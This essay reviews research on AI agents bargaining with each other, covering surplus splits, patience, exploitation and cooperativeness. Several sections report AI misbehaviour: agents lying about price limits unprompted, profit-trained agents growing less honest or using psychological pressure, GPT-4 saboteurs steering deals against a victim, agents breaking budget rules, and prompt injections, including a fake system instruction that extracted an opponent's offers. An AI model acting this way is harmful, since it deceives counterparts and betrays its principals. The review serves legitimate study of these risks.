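The language models took an average of 2.98 rounds. Sellers who moved first proposed an average of 60.5 units, which was close to the average of the two possible demands and a poor fit for either. The deals captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before the charge for delay. After the charge, they captured only 66.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent in the benchmark. The flagship models captured 98.9 per cent before the charge, the middle tier 96.4 and the weakest tier 91.0. The flagships were also the slowest, averaging 3.25 rounds, so the charge erased their lead.

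The buyers made limited use of their private information about demand. In a classification of the agents' reasoning, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8 per cent per negotiation. The rate was lowest when buyers were impatient, which is when, by the arithmetic above, they had the most reason to lie. Agents evidently do not always exploit knowing more than their opponent. Similarly, Cosentino and colleagues found that agents who knew the other side's priorities did not use this to get better terms. The supply-chain study has no version in which the seller also knows the demand, so we can't say how much the buyers benefited from their information.

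### Deals that are worse than no deal

In the supply-chain study, 19.2 per cent of the weakest tier's contracts were loss-making, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which works through a problem step by step before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does, had a rate of 2.9 per cent. The two models with the highest rates are also among the oldest, so *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does not attribute the difference to reasoning alone.

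Buyers made losses in 5.1 per cent of negotiations and sellers in 1.4 per cent, even though buyers had the better information. In 109 of the 138 loss-making errors, the payment was above the buyer's expected revenue. A seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit, while a buyer has to work out expected sales. If a low-demand buyer multiplies 40 units by $60, it gets a revenue of $2,400 and may accept a payment of $2,300. By that calculation it gains $100, but its expected revenue is $2,161, so it should expect to lose $139.

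Consumers would face similar risks. Anthropic compares its results with earlier research on model size, in which agents bargained over consumer products such as cars. Weaker sellers facing a buyer that used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, received 9.5 per cent less on average than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did. Weaker buyers paid about 2 per cent more.

Some of the losses in those experiments came from models breaking the rules. The small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed to exceed its budget in 11.8 per cent of negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 6.3 and 5.8 per cent. Most of the newer models stayed below 3 per cent for both.

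A buyer agent could stay within its budget and still get a poor price for its principal. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price that fell within them, so they got smaller reductions than buyers with tight ones. The buyer in the price example, who values the item at $100, would make the same mistake by treating any price under $100 as good enough. Some buyers also revealed their budget early, against instructions, and the seller then moved its price towards that figure, even when the budget was above the list price.

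### The same model as buyer and as seller

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also paired the flagship models of three developers, with each model playing both roles. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, with self-play results on the diagonal.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
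| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max is by far the softest seller but also the hardest buyer, taking the largest share from each of the three sellers. The study describes Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, with an average of 66.7 per cent as a buyer. But half of that average comes from buying from Qwen, which Qwen itself did only in self-play. A principal that picked a model from one overall ranking could get a poor seller or miss a good buyer.

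Among models from one developer, the more capable model did better as both buyer and seller. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, the buyer's share was 41.9 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 52.3 per cent with GPT-5.2. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same upgrade raised the buyer's share only from 35.2 to 37.9 per cent, so the benefit of a more capable model depends a good deal on the opposing model.

Speaking first made little difference. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers took 54.1 per cent if they opened and 52.8 per cent if they didn't.

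### Patience as an instruction

Patience affected the division much more. The software told both agents how much each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay. When the buyer kept 90 per cent of its profit per round and the seller only 40, the buyer's share of the surplus was about 91 per cent in the benchmark and 70.9 per cent with the models. With the positions reversed, the buyer's share was 13 per cent in the benchmark and 40.2 per cent with the models. In the $60–$100 example, this second case means a price of $94.80 for rational players and about $83.90 for the models. The models favoured the patient side but stayed much closer to an even split than theory predicts.

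*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that patience has the strongest influence on the division, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. But the four factors in that calculation together explain only about 15 per cent of the total variation, and they don't include the model's developer.

A language-model agent's patience is set by its prompt, so a principal in a hurry can instruct its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. Seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when told that their principal kept 90 per cent of its profit per round than when told the true figure, 70 per cent. The opponent received the inflated figure as fact and could not check it. An apparent difference in patience can therefore come from how the principals wrote their prompts.

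### Disadvantage or exploitation

A Haiku user who overpays by $2.45 for a book has lost money to an agent that nobody told to look for weak opponents. People disagree about whether to call this exploitation.

One reason to do so is that the principal loses the same amount of money whether or not the other agent intended it. Intentions are hard to establish in software, and a measure like the one in the Princeton thesis avoids the problem by looking only at outcomes. The losses in Project Deal were also systematic, and the people who bore them did not seem to notice them. Those people still gained from trading, but on a common philosophical account, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which is possible even if the victim ends up better off than with no deal. The agent's principal may also have intentions even if the agent has none. For example, a retailer might buy the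 best available model because it expects to make extra profit from customers who use cheap ones.

A measure that looks only at outcomes can also label a helpful opponent an exploiter. In the earlier table, B gets 5.6 points from the more capable agent and would have had 5 from a weak one. Some unequal divisions simply reflect differences in patience. In Rubinstein's theory, the party that can wait longer gets more, so a seller who is in no hurry can get a larger share without wronging anyone.

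The $2.45 also probably understates how much an opponent could exploit Haiku. It is an average loss to opponents that were not searching for ways to exploit it, whereas exploitability is the loss to a best reply.

It seems better to call an unequal result exploitation only if the stronger side's behaviour depends on the other side's weakness, and to call it a disadvantage otherwise. If an Opus seller asks every buyer for $60 for the ruby, a Haiku buyer who pays it is at a disadvantage. If the seller asks Opus buyers for $60 and Haiku buyers for $75 because Haiku buyers tend to pay, that is exploitation, even if the messages are polite. Project Deal found a disadvantage but did not establish whether there was exploitation. An experiment could settle this by telling sellers which model the buyer uses, choosing the label at random so that it is sometimes false, and checking whether the asking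 price changes with the label.

This standard still covers a lot of normal bargaining. A seller who holds firm because the buyer keeps raising its offer is also exploiting a weakness, and most people would not object. Fairness may depend on whether the weaker side's principal knew about the difference and could have acted on it. The Haiku users could not, because Anthropic assigned the models randomly and secretly.

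## Hostile opponents: hard bargaining, deception and manipulation

An opponent that tries to win at the other side's expense can take much more than the few dollars that Opus agents gained from Haiku agents in Project Deal. How much it can take depends partly on the methods it is willing to use.

### Four grades of opponent

Suppose the buyer's agent in the $60–$100 example is cooperative. It opens at $65, answers every offer with a concession, treats the seller's claims as true, and prefers a deal to no deal.

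A hard bargainer relies only on its offers, opening high and conceding slowly or not at all, and says nothing false. The seller that opened at $110 and conceded a third as fast as the buyer bargained this way and got $98.75. In the first round it conceded $3 and the buyer conceded $9 in return, because the buyer rewards any concession regardless of its size.

A deceiver misstates facts or feigns a need. If the seller falsely claims that the item cost it $85, a buyer who believes this and wants an equal split will offer $92.50. The buyer gains $7.50 and thinks the seller gains the same, but the seller gains $32.50. A buyer can also get the item for $65 by falsely pleading to a trusting seller that it has only $70.

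A lie can also lose the sale. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $80 or $100. If it honestly says its cost is $60, it sells at $70 or $80 and gains $15 on average. If it claims a cost of $79, it sells at $79.50 or $89.50 and gains $24.50 on average. If it claims $85, a buyer with an $80 limit leaves, and the average gain falls to $16.25.

A manipulator targets the other agent's model instead of negotiating the terms. It may flatter, insult or threaten, or use prompt injection, which means planting text that the other model mistakes for instructions it should follow. A manipulated buyer might pay $95 for something another seller would have sold for $75, costing its principal $20. Manipulation can overlap with deception, as with fake begging, which is both a false claim and an appeal to sympathy.

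A saboteur will give up some of its own gain to make the other side lose. Suppose the seller's principal competes with the buyer, and counts each dollar the buyer gains as a $2 loss to itself. The seller will then refuse any price below about $86.67, including $80, which would earn it $20. A hard bargainer may make the same offers for most of the talks, but at the deadline it will accept $80 and the saboteur won't. By then, a rival seller's offer of $90 may have expired. A buyer that kept negotiating with the saboteur because it preferred a deal to none then ends up with nothing instead of a $10 gain.

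### What people and the law accept

Most people consider hard bargaining fair, even if they dislike facing it. The law also largely allows it. In England and the United States, a seller generally has no duty to offer a good price or to keep negotiating.

Whether a lie is permitted in a negotiation depends on what it is about. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but the official comment ordinarily excludes estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a client would accept. By that convention, "I can't go below $85" is an ordinary bluff, even from a seller who would take $61. "This cost me $85" and "another buyer has offered $95" are claims of fact. If they are false and the buyer relies on them, a court may find fraud.

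Insults usually break no law, but some threats can make a contract voidable. Prompt injection is too new to have settled rules, though laws on fraud or computer misuse might apply. Injection is hard to defend as persuasion because it gives the other principal no reason to agree. The law on sabotage varies by country. French and German law require parties to negotiate contracts in good faith, so someone who negotiates with no intention of agreeing may be liable for the other side's losses. English law imposes no such general duty.

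### A seller that will not move

Legitimate tactics can still cost the other side a lot of money. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as buyers of 128 real products, with four negotiations for each product. The seller ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to high. The shares cover completed deals only.

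| Seller's instructions | Buyer's share of surplus | Same share in the $60–$100 example |
|---|---|---|
| No particular manner | 43.8% | $82.48 |
| Beg desperately for a higher price | 41.9% | $83.24 |
| Insult and threaten the buyer | 13.9% | $94.44 |
| Praise its own position and refuse nearly all offers | 1.6% | $99.36 |

The stubborn seller did the most damage, though it did little more than refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, kept less than 1 per cent of the surplus against it. Better deals were possible, since a much smaller buyer that the researchers had trained to seek profit kept 13.3 per cent.

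An opponent with ordinary instructions can still bargain hard. When the seller was also GPT-5.4 and had no hostile persona, the GPT-5.4 buyer kept only about 18 per cent of the surplus, not much more than it kept against the smaller model when it used insults.

In one transcript, an untrained Qwen3-30B buyer used up its whole bargaining range in two turns by treating its spending limit as a target. It had a budget of $56 and opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer went straight to $56.

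*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NegotiationArena, found an odder version of this habit in GPT-4. The researchers gave the buyer a limit about ten times the seller's cost, so that almost any asking price was a bargain. In 41 per cent of games, the buyer offered more than the seller had asked for, compared with 11 per cent for a buyer with an ordinary limit. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 thought it had to meet the seller in the middle, even when the middle was worse for it than the seller's asking price.

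### Begging and insults

Bianchi and colleagues also ran an early test of emotional tactics. In one of their games, the first player holds $100 and the two players take turns proposing how to split it. If they never agree, both get nothing. Both players were GPT-4. The first always had ordinary instructions, while the second had either ordinary instructions, orders to fake desperation and beg, or orders to be cunning and humiliate its opponent. Each pairing played each of three games 80 times.

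Feigned desperation raised payoffs by 20 per cent. Insults had a more mixed effect, although people sometimes quote the same figure for aggression. In the $100 game, the insulting player got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, whereas a player with ordinary instructions almost never did. But more of the talks collapsed, so its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults. For example, a player that gets $70 when talks succeed would average $49 if three in ten talks failed. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), which gave negotiating agents different emotional states, similarly reports a trade-off between bargaining power and the chance of agreement.

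These GPT-4 results are now dated. Liu and colleagues tested a fairly close modern counterpart, although their game is different and the seller does the begging. Begging raised the seller's share against GPT-5.4 from 56.2 to 58.1 per cent, a relative increase of about 3 per cent. The relative increase was about 5 per cent against DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, and 12 per cent against the untrained Qwen3-30B. Liu and colleagues attribute the buyers' weak results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but the stronger models did nearly as badly when nobody begged.

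Insults seem to have become more profitable for sellers. Against the insulting seller, GPT-5.4 averaged 12.6 per cent of the surplus with failed talks counted as zero, and 13.9 per cent in completed deals, so it must have reached a deal in about nine negotiations out of ten, as it did with the ordinary seller. The insulting seller got a much better price without the collapsed talks that had cancelled out its gains against GPT-4.

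That doesn't prove that the insults themselves worked. A model told to be aggressive probably also asks for more and concedes less, and the stubborn seller shows that this alone can move the price. An experimenter could separate the two effects by fixing the seller's offers in advance and varying only the language around them. If the buyer still paid more when insulted, the insults would have manipulated the buyer.

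Ríos and colleagues returned to NegotiationArena with models from 2025. They left out the earlier begging and insults, but found that a strong model could still dominate the $100 game. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini when it made the first proposal.

Confusion can have the same effect as manipulation. In one of the 2024 games, GPT-4 offered an even split and its opponent, the weaker GPT-3.5, replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but by the end it was offering most of its own money. In another game, Claude 2.1 agreed to pay $10 that it did not have. Bianchi and colleagues point out that an attacker could make such mistakes on purpose. Current models may not fall for these errors, but they would be easy to include in a test.

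### Lies about price limits

Newer models mislead each other about their reservation prices without being told to. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices. In some versions, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range its opponent's was drawn from.

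GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. The table gives the average scores, with the prices converted to the $60–$100 example.

| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Price | Honesty of informed buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
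| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | $71.60 | 1.02 | $87.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | $71.52 | 1.01 | $85.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | $73.24 | 1.16 | $85.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | $76.32 | 1.26 | $86.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | $76.68 | 1.23 | $86.04 |

In one negotiation, a Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. An Opus 4.7 seller went further and stated a minimum about $1 above its real one. Under the convention American lawyers use, many of these statements would probably count as acceptable bluffing, but a false statement about what the seller had paid for the goods would not.

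The uninformed agents were slightly credulous, scoring from 2.25 to 2.69 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The informed side got the worse price in every case, although an informed, dishonest agent ought to do well against a trusting opponent. Informed sellers sold for less than $80, and informed buyers paid more than $80. When both sides knew both limits, all five models settled close to the midpoint.

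This is the reverse of what bargaining theory predicts. It also conflicts with the Gemini experiments of Deng and colleagues, in which a hurried seller did worse when it didn't know the buyer's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that informed agents gave way to their opponents' extreme offers, which made no factual claim for them to doubt. Another possible explanation is that informed agents work out the midpoint between the two limits and start near it, while their uninformed opponents start further away. Settling halfway between the opening offers would then favour the uninformed side. The agents' opening offers would show whether this happened.

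The results do not show that lying is useless. No version had the informed agent tell the truth, and an honest agent might have done even worse. Comparing the more honest models with the less honest ones doesn't show whether lying helps either, because each model bargained only with its copy, so all five averaged about half the surplus, as the symmetry argument requires. A better test would instruct a random half of the informed agents to be truthful and compare their prices with the others'.

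Training an agent only for profit made it tougher and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, against an untrained copy. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the surplus. Training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. On the five-point honesty scale, the trained buyers' scores fell by 0.35 and the sellers' by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

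The lies may not have caused these losses. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its messages stayed as bland as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. Such an agent resembles a hard bargainer more than a deceiver, and a monitor that read only its messages could miss the problem. Other profit-seeking agents do change their language. In *EvoEmo* (2025), an evolutionary search for sellers that got high prices produced sellers that used psychological pressure and mild deception. The paper attributes this to a payoff that rewarded a high price and barely penalised how the seller got it.

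### A saboteur among six

A saboteur can block a two-party deal by refusing to agree, but in a larger group it has to influence the others. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues studied this in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024), using negotiations over a construction project. Six parties, including a project leader, a funding ministry, environmentalists and a workers' union, negotiated five issues with 720 possible combinations. Each party had a secret score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. After 24 rounds, the leader proposed a final deal, which passed if at least five parties, including the leader and the ministry, got their minimum. About 55 combinations met this test.

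The researchers described each role by the weights an agent gives to its own score and to its estimates of the others' scores. A compromising agent gives itself no more weight than anyone else. A greedy agent gives itself far more, but still aims for a deal. A saboteur gives its victim a negative weight and does best if the talks fail. The researchers assigned these roles through plain-language instructions and did not tell any agent the others' roles.

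These are the results with GPT-4 in every role, from about 20 games per version.

| Version | Deal passed | All six parties satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 33% |
| One greedy party, seeking limits on the project | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy project leader | 27% | 9% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63% | Not reported |
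| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% | Not reported |

Because there were so few games, each success rate has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points, and only the fall to 27 per cent under a greedy leader is clearly more than chance. The test was also stricter in the saboteur versions, where the deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties. In the other versions, the deal could leave out one party, as long as it was not the leader or the ministry. The stricter test may explain some of the fall to 63 and 58 per cent.

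The transcripts show more about how the compromising agents reacted. In one game with a greedy party, the others gradually converged on the deal that gave that party its highest score. In another, the leader tried to accommodate everyone by proposing a deal worth 49 points to itself, below its minimum of 55, aiming for the ten-point bonus it would receive if all six agreed. A preference for agreement can therefore cause failure, because a deal that violates the leader's own minimum doesn't pass.

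The saboteurs had orders to isolate one party by backing options that it would oppose and others might like. When the saboteur picked its own victim, the other agents often noticed that its proposals differed from the majority's and stayed with the majority, though one of them still adopted some of its options. An assigned victim was at greater risk, especially if the saboteur's preferences matched those of the leader and the ministry. The leader then sided with the saboteur on some options, and the leader's proposals gave the victim a lower score on average, although the agents that compromised with the saboteur did not intend this harm.

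Sabotage took some ability. GPT-3.5 could not carry out the same instructions, but it could still make a negotiation fail by accident. With GPT-3.5 as the leader and GPT-4 in the other roles, the success rate fell from 81 to 50 per cent, mostly because the leader kept proposing deals below its own minimum. A principal who sees only that the talks failed can't tell whether an agent sabotaged them or was incompetent.

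Like NegotiationArena, this experiment is now dated, since current models make far fewer of the arithmetic errors that spoiled many of the games. The newer tests by Liu and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues have only two parties, so they cannot show whether a current model would still join a coalition against a victim.

### False advertising and injected instructions

An opponent may manipulate an agent before bargaining starts. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay. The customers wanted Mexican food or building work. Some businesses put manipulative text in their public descriptions, and the researchers counted the payments those businesses received.

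The manipulative texts included invented awards and customer reviews, and false warnings about competitors. Two others were prompt injections, one mild and one written as an emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the emergency injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Injections often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary sales tricks also worked on these models.

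The researchers wrote a fixed list of these attacks in advance. An attacker who kept adjusting the text against a particular model might do better, so Sonnet 4.5's result is evidence only that it resists known tricks. A successful injection can also cost a buyer far more than hard bargaining. In the price example, a hard bargainer can take at most $40 from a buyer that keeps to its limit. If an injected instruction makes the buyer ignore that limit, it can lose as much as the payment system lets it spend.

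### Taking the first proposal

A seller could also exploit the customers' agents without saying anything false, by sending its proposal first. The agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1's choices in the building market were the most balanced, with 60 per cent for the first proposal and 13.3 per cent for the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

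They call this anchoring but also describe the agents as satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing is the better description because the agents stop before they see later offers, whereas an anchored agent would consider those offers but judge them badly because of the first number.

Suppose three sellers offer the item at $90, $80 and $70, in that order. A satisficing buyer with a limit of $100 accepts $90 and gains $10 instead of $30. An anchored buyer would wait for all three offers and could still see that $70 is the lowest. The anchor would harm the buyer afterwards, if the $90 offer led it to counter with $65 instead of $62.

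Comparing first offers with final prices can't separate anchoring from satisficing. If the first seller raises its price from $80 to $90, a buyer that takes the first acceptable offer pays $10 more, which looks like a very strong anchoring effect. A better test would deliver all the proposals at once, in random order. If the preference for the first proposal then disappeared, it would have come from not waiting. Bansal and colleagues did something similar with search results. A business's position in the list made little difference to GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that these models can compare options that arrive together.

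Accepting the first proposal hurts customers when better offers arrive later. But the search-result test used three identical businesses, and if their proposals were equally good too, the agents lost nothing by not waiting. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, which should have helped the customers. Instead, their total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them.

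A hostile seller could profit from this habit by answering every enquiry instantly with a price of $95. The seller would not need to lie or attack the buyer's software, and the buyer's agent would report a completed purchase $5 under budget.

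## Whether cooperativeness makes an agent exploitable

Many of the agents that lost money in these experiments kept conceding to opponents who gave little back, so it is tempting to blame cooperativeness itself. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable, so the models concede readily when they negotiate.
2. An opponent can accept these concessions and offer few or none in return.
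3. Therefore, the more cooperative an agent is, the more it loses.

The conclusion also assumes that cooperative agents concede readily, and that they lose more by conceding than they gain from the deals this saves. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the first premise is weaker than it looks.

### Do helpful models concede readily?

Some language-model agents clearly concede too much. GPT-5.4 kept almost none of the surplus against a stubborn seller, and Kirshner and colleagues found agents more inclined than people to accept poor terms. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with several players. The language models traded conservatively, which is consistent with conceding too much, though trading cautiously doesn't necessarily mean being generous.

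A general wish to please doesn't fully explain other results. Shah and colleagues found that their models settled on fixed points at the edges of the bargaining range, whatever their bargaining power. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-Max were both soft sellers but hard buyers. A wish to please should weaken a model in both roles, so something about how these models understand selling must also affect their bargaining.

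It is also unclear whether training for helpfulness causes the concessions. A buyer that immediately offers its spending limit may be trying to please the seller, or it may have mistaken the limit for a target. None of these experiments includes a direct test, which would compare the same model before and after helpfulness training against the same scripted seller.

### Withholding concessions in return

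The second premise has better support, but whether it holds depends on the rule an agent follows when conceding. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored this around 1980 in tournaments between computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. With the usual scoring, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

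Compare two cooperative programs. One always cooperates. The other, called tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. These are their scores over ten rounds:

| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against a constant betrayer | The betrayer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |

A program that always betrays scores 50 points against one that always cooperates. Against tit for tat it scores only 14, where cooperating would have earned it 30. Tit for tat treats a cooperative partner just as well as the program that always cooperates does, but it doesn't reward betrayal.

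The buyer in the price example conceded $9 when the seller conceded $3, because its rule was to close a fifth of the gap in every round. A buyer that matched the seller's concessions dollar for dollar would have conceded $3. A seller that refused to concede would get no concessions from this matching buyer, and no sale unless it asked for $65 or less. The argument therefore applies to an agent that concedes regardless of what the other side does, and much less to one that concedes in return for something.

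### Manner, joint value and concession

A cooperative negotiator may be one that is warm, one that looks for joint gains, or one that concedes unconditionally. Suppose the seller asks for $110. A warm buyer can thank the seller, ask how it arrived at that figure, and keep its own offer at $65. A buyer looking for joint gains might offer to accept later delivery in exchange for a lower price, if waiting costs it $2 and saves the seller $10. A buyer that concedes unconditionally would raise its offer to $74 simply because it is its turn.

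Only the last of these buyers gives money away regardless of what the seller does. The others might also be weak bargainers, since a model with a friendly tone may also tend to concede, but the weakness would then come from that model's tendency to concede rather than from friendliness itself. An experiment has to separate these behaviours to show which one causes a loss.

### Warm and dominant agents in a tournament

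The largest experiment of this kind is a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports 180,098 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 278 people in more than 40 countries. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Before each set of instructions, the researchers added a standard sentence telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that differences between agents would come from the entrants' instructions.

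In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles.

GPT-4.5 then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness and advocacy for one's own interests, including advice on how to set anchors. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings largely matched the model's.

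Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how an agent's results changed with each additional point of warmth, holding dominance constant. The table shows their estimates multiplied by 50 to compare agents whose warmth scores are 50 points apart.

| Scenario | Average result | Effect of 50 points more warmth, failed talks included | Same effect in completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37.34 | +$6.00 | −$6.00 |
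| Chair | $27.64 | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents did better in all four scenarios because they reached more deals, although in three of the four they earned less from each deal. Between 25 and 37 per cent of talks failed, depending on the scenario. An agent without a deal got nothing in the furniture scenarios and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the contract ones.

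Warm agents could earn less per deal without conceding more to any opponent if they also close low-profit deals that cold agents lose. Suppose a cold agent and a warm one each face an easy opponent, from whom they can get $20, and a difficult one, from whom they can get only $6. Both agents close the easy deal, but the difficult opponent walks out on the cold agent and stays with the warm one. The warm agent then averages $13 per deal and the cold one $20, although the warm agent made $26 in total and got the same terms from the easy opponent. We can't tell from the published averages how much of the difference comes from concessions and how much from these extra deals.

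Warmth didn't help the agents find better trades either. In the two contract scenarios, completed deals had about the same joint value for warm and cold agents, so warm agents created more value overall only because they reached deals more often.

These are correlations, since entrants chose their own instructions. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a clearer one, and the definition of warmth includes understanding what the other side needs, which is useful whatever the tone. Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1 per cent of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. The averages are informative because there were so many negotiations, but knowing only that an agent is warm would help very little in predicting its next deal.

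### Firmness without coldness

In the chair scenario, an agent with 50 more points of dominance earned about $4 more per completed deal and $3 more overall, counting failed talks. An extra 50 points of warmth produced the same overall gain. In the other three scenarios, dominance did not significantly affect agents' overall earnings.

Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents tended to cause impasses, which reduced those agents' gains. Their estimates give this little support, because dominance had no significant effect on the rate of agreement in any individual scenario. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often. The evidence linking failed talks to coldness is stronger than the evidence linking them to dominance.

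Warmth and dominance showed no significant interaction, so a firm agent could be warm without losing the benefit of either. An entry called Therapist 2.0 combined them. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it was told to act as a therapist, put rapport above everything, and then use what it learned "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression. Another entry, The Art of the Deal, was told to be ruthless and ignore fairness. Other agents walked out on it so often that it struggled to claim value. These two entries were picked from hundreds, but they illustrate the difference between a warm manner and a soft bargaining position.

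After seeing their preliminary results, the 157 people who submitted agents to both rounds seem to have drawn the opposite lesson and, on average, made their agents less warm and more dominant. The average agreement rate fell from 75 per cent for the table to 68 per cent for the chair. Both were simple price negotiations, so the tougher instructions may have contributed to the fall, though the scenarios could have differed in other ways.

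Vaccaro and colleagues compare the success of warm agents with Axelrod's finding that "nice" programs did well, but the comparison is loose. Axelrod's nice programs were never the first to betray, whereas warmth is a matter of tone, and an agent can write friendly messages while taking everything on offer. His programs also met repeatedly and could retaliate, while the agents in the study negotiated each deal as if it were their only one.

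### An attack that worked on warm and cold agents alike

One of the entries that claimed the most value did so by prompt injection. Inject+Voss sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". Whenever the opponent then proposed something worse than the offers it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a technique from Chris Voss, the author of a popular negotiation manual.

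If Inject+Voss is buying in the $60–$100 example and the seller lists $95, $80 and $62, the buyer has no reason to pay $80, however firm the seller sounds. The seller has not conceded anything yet and may have been told to be ruthless, but it loses because its model follows instructions from a source it should not trust.

This obedience is a kind of helpfulness, and it could well come from training. But making an agent colder or slower to concede would not obviously make it less obedient. The attack had a drawback in the competition, where Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on opponents, which counted towards the overall result.

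### Creating value without giving it away

Agents could look for joint value without sacrificing their own share. NegoMate, the competition's overall winner, had instructions to work out its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each negotiation. The entry that earned the most points for itself in the contract scenarios prepared in a similar way. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, and its opponents gave it the second-highest ratings of any entry. It had instructions to keep its reasoning hidden, so it could find good trades without revealing its limits.

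By contrast, the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment gave buyers the options they wanted without asking for a higher price. Searching for joint value becomes a weakness when an agent does not claim a share of the value it finds. An agent built to maximize the sum of both sides' gains has this weakness because its objective does not reward claiming a larger share.

### Ruthless and cooperative traders of books

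Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes closer to testing a cooperative objective. Reportedly 201 employees across six offices each brought a book to give away and spent five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and traded on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers used these rankings to measure how well each agent had served its principal. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

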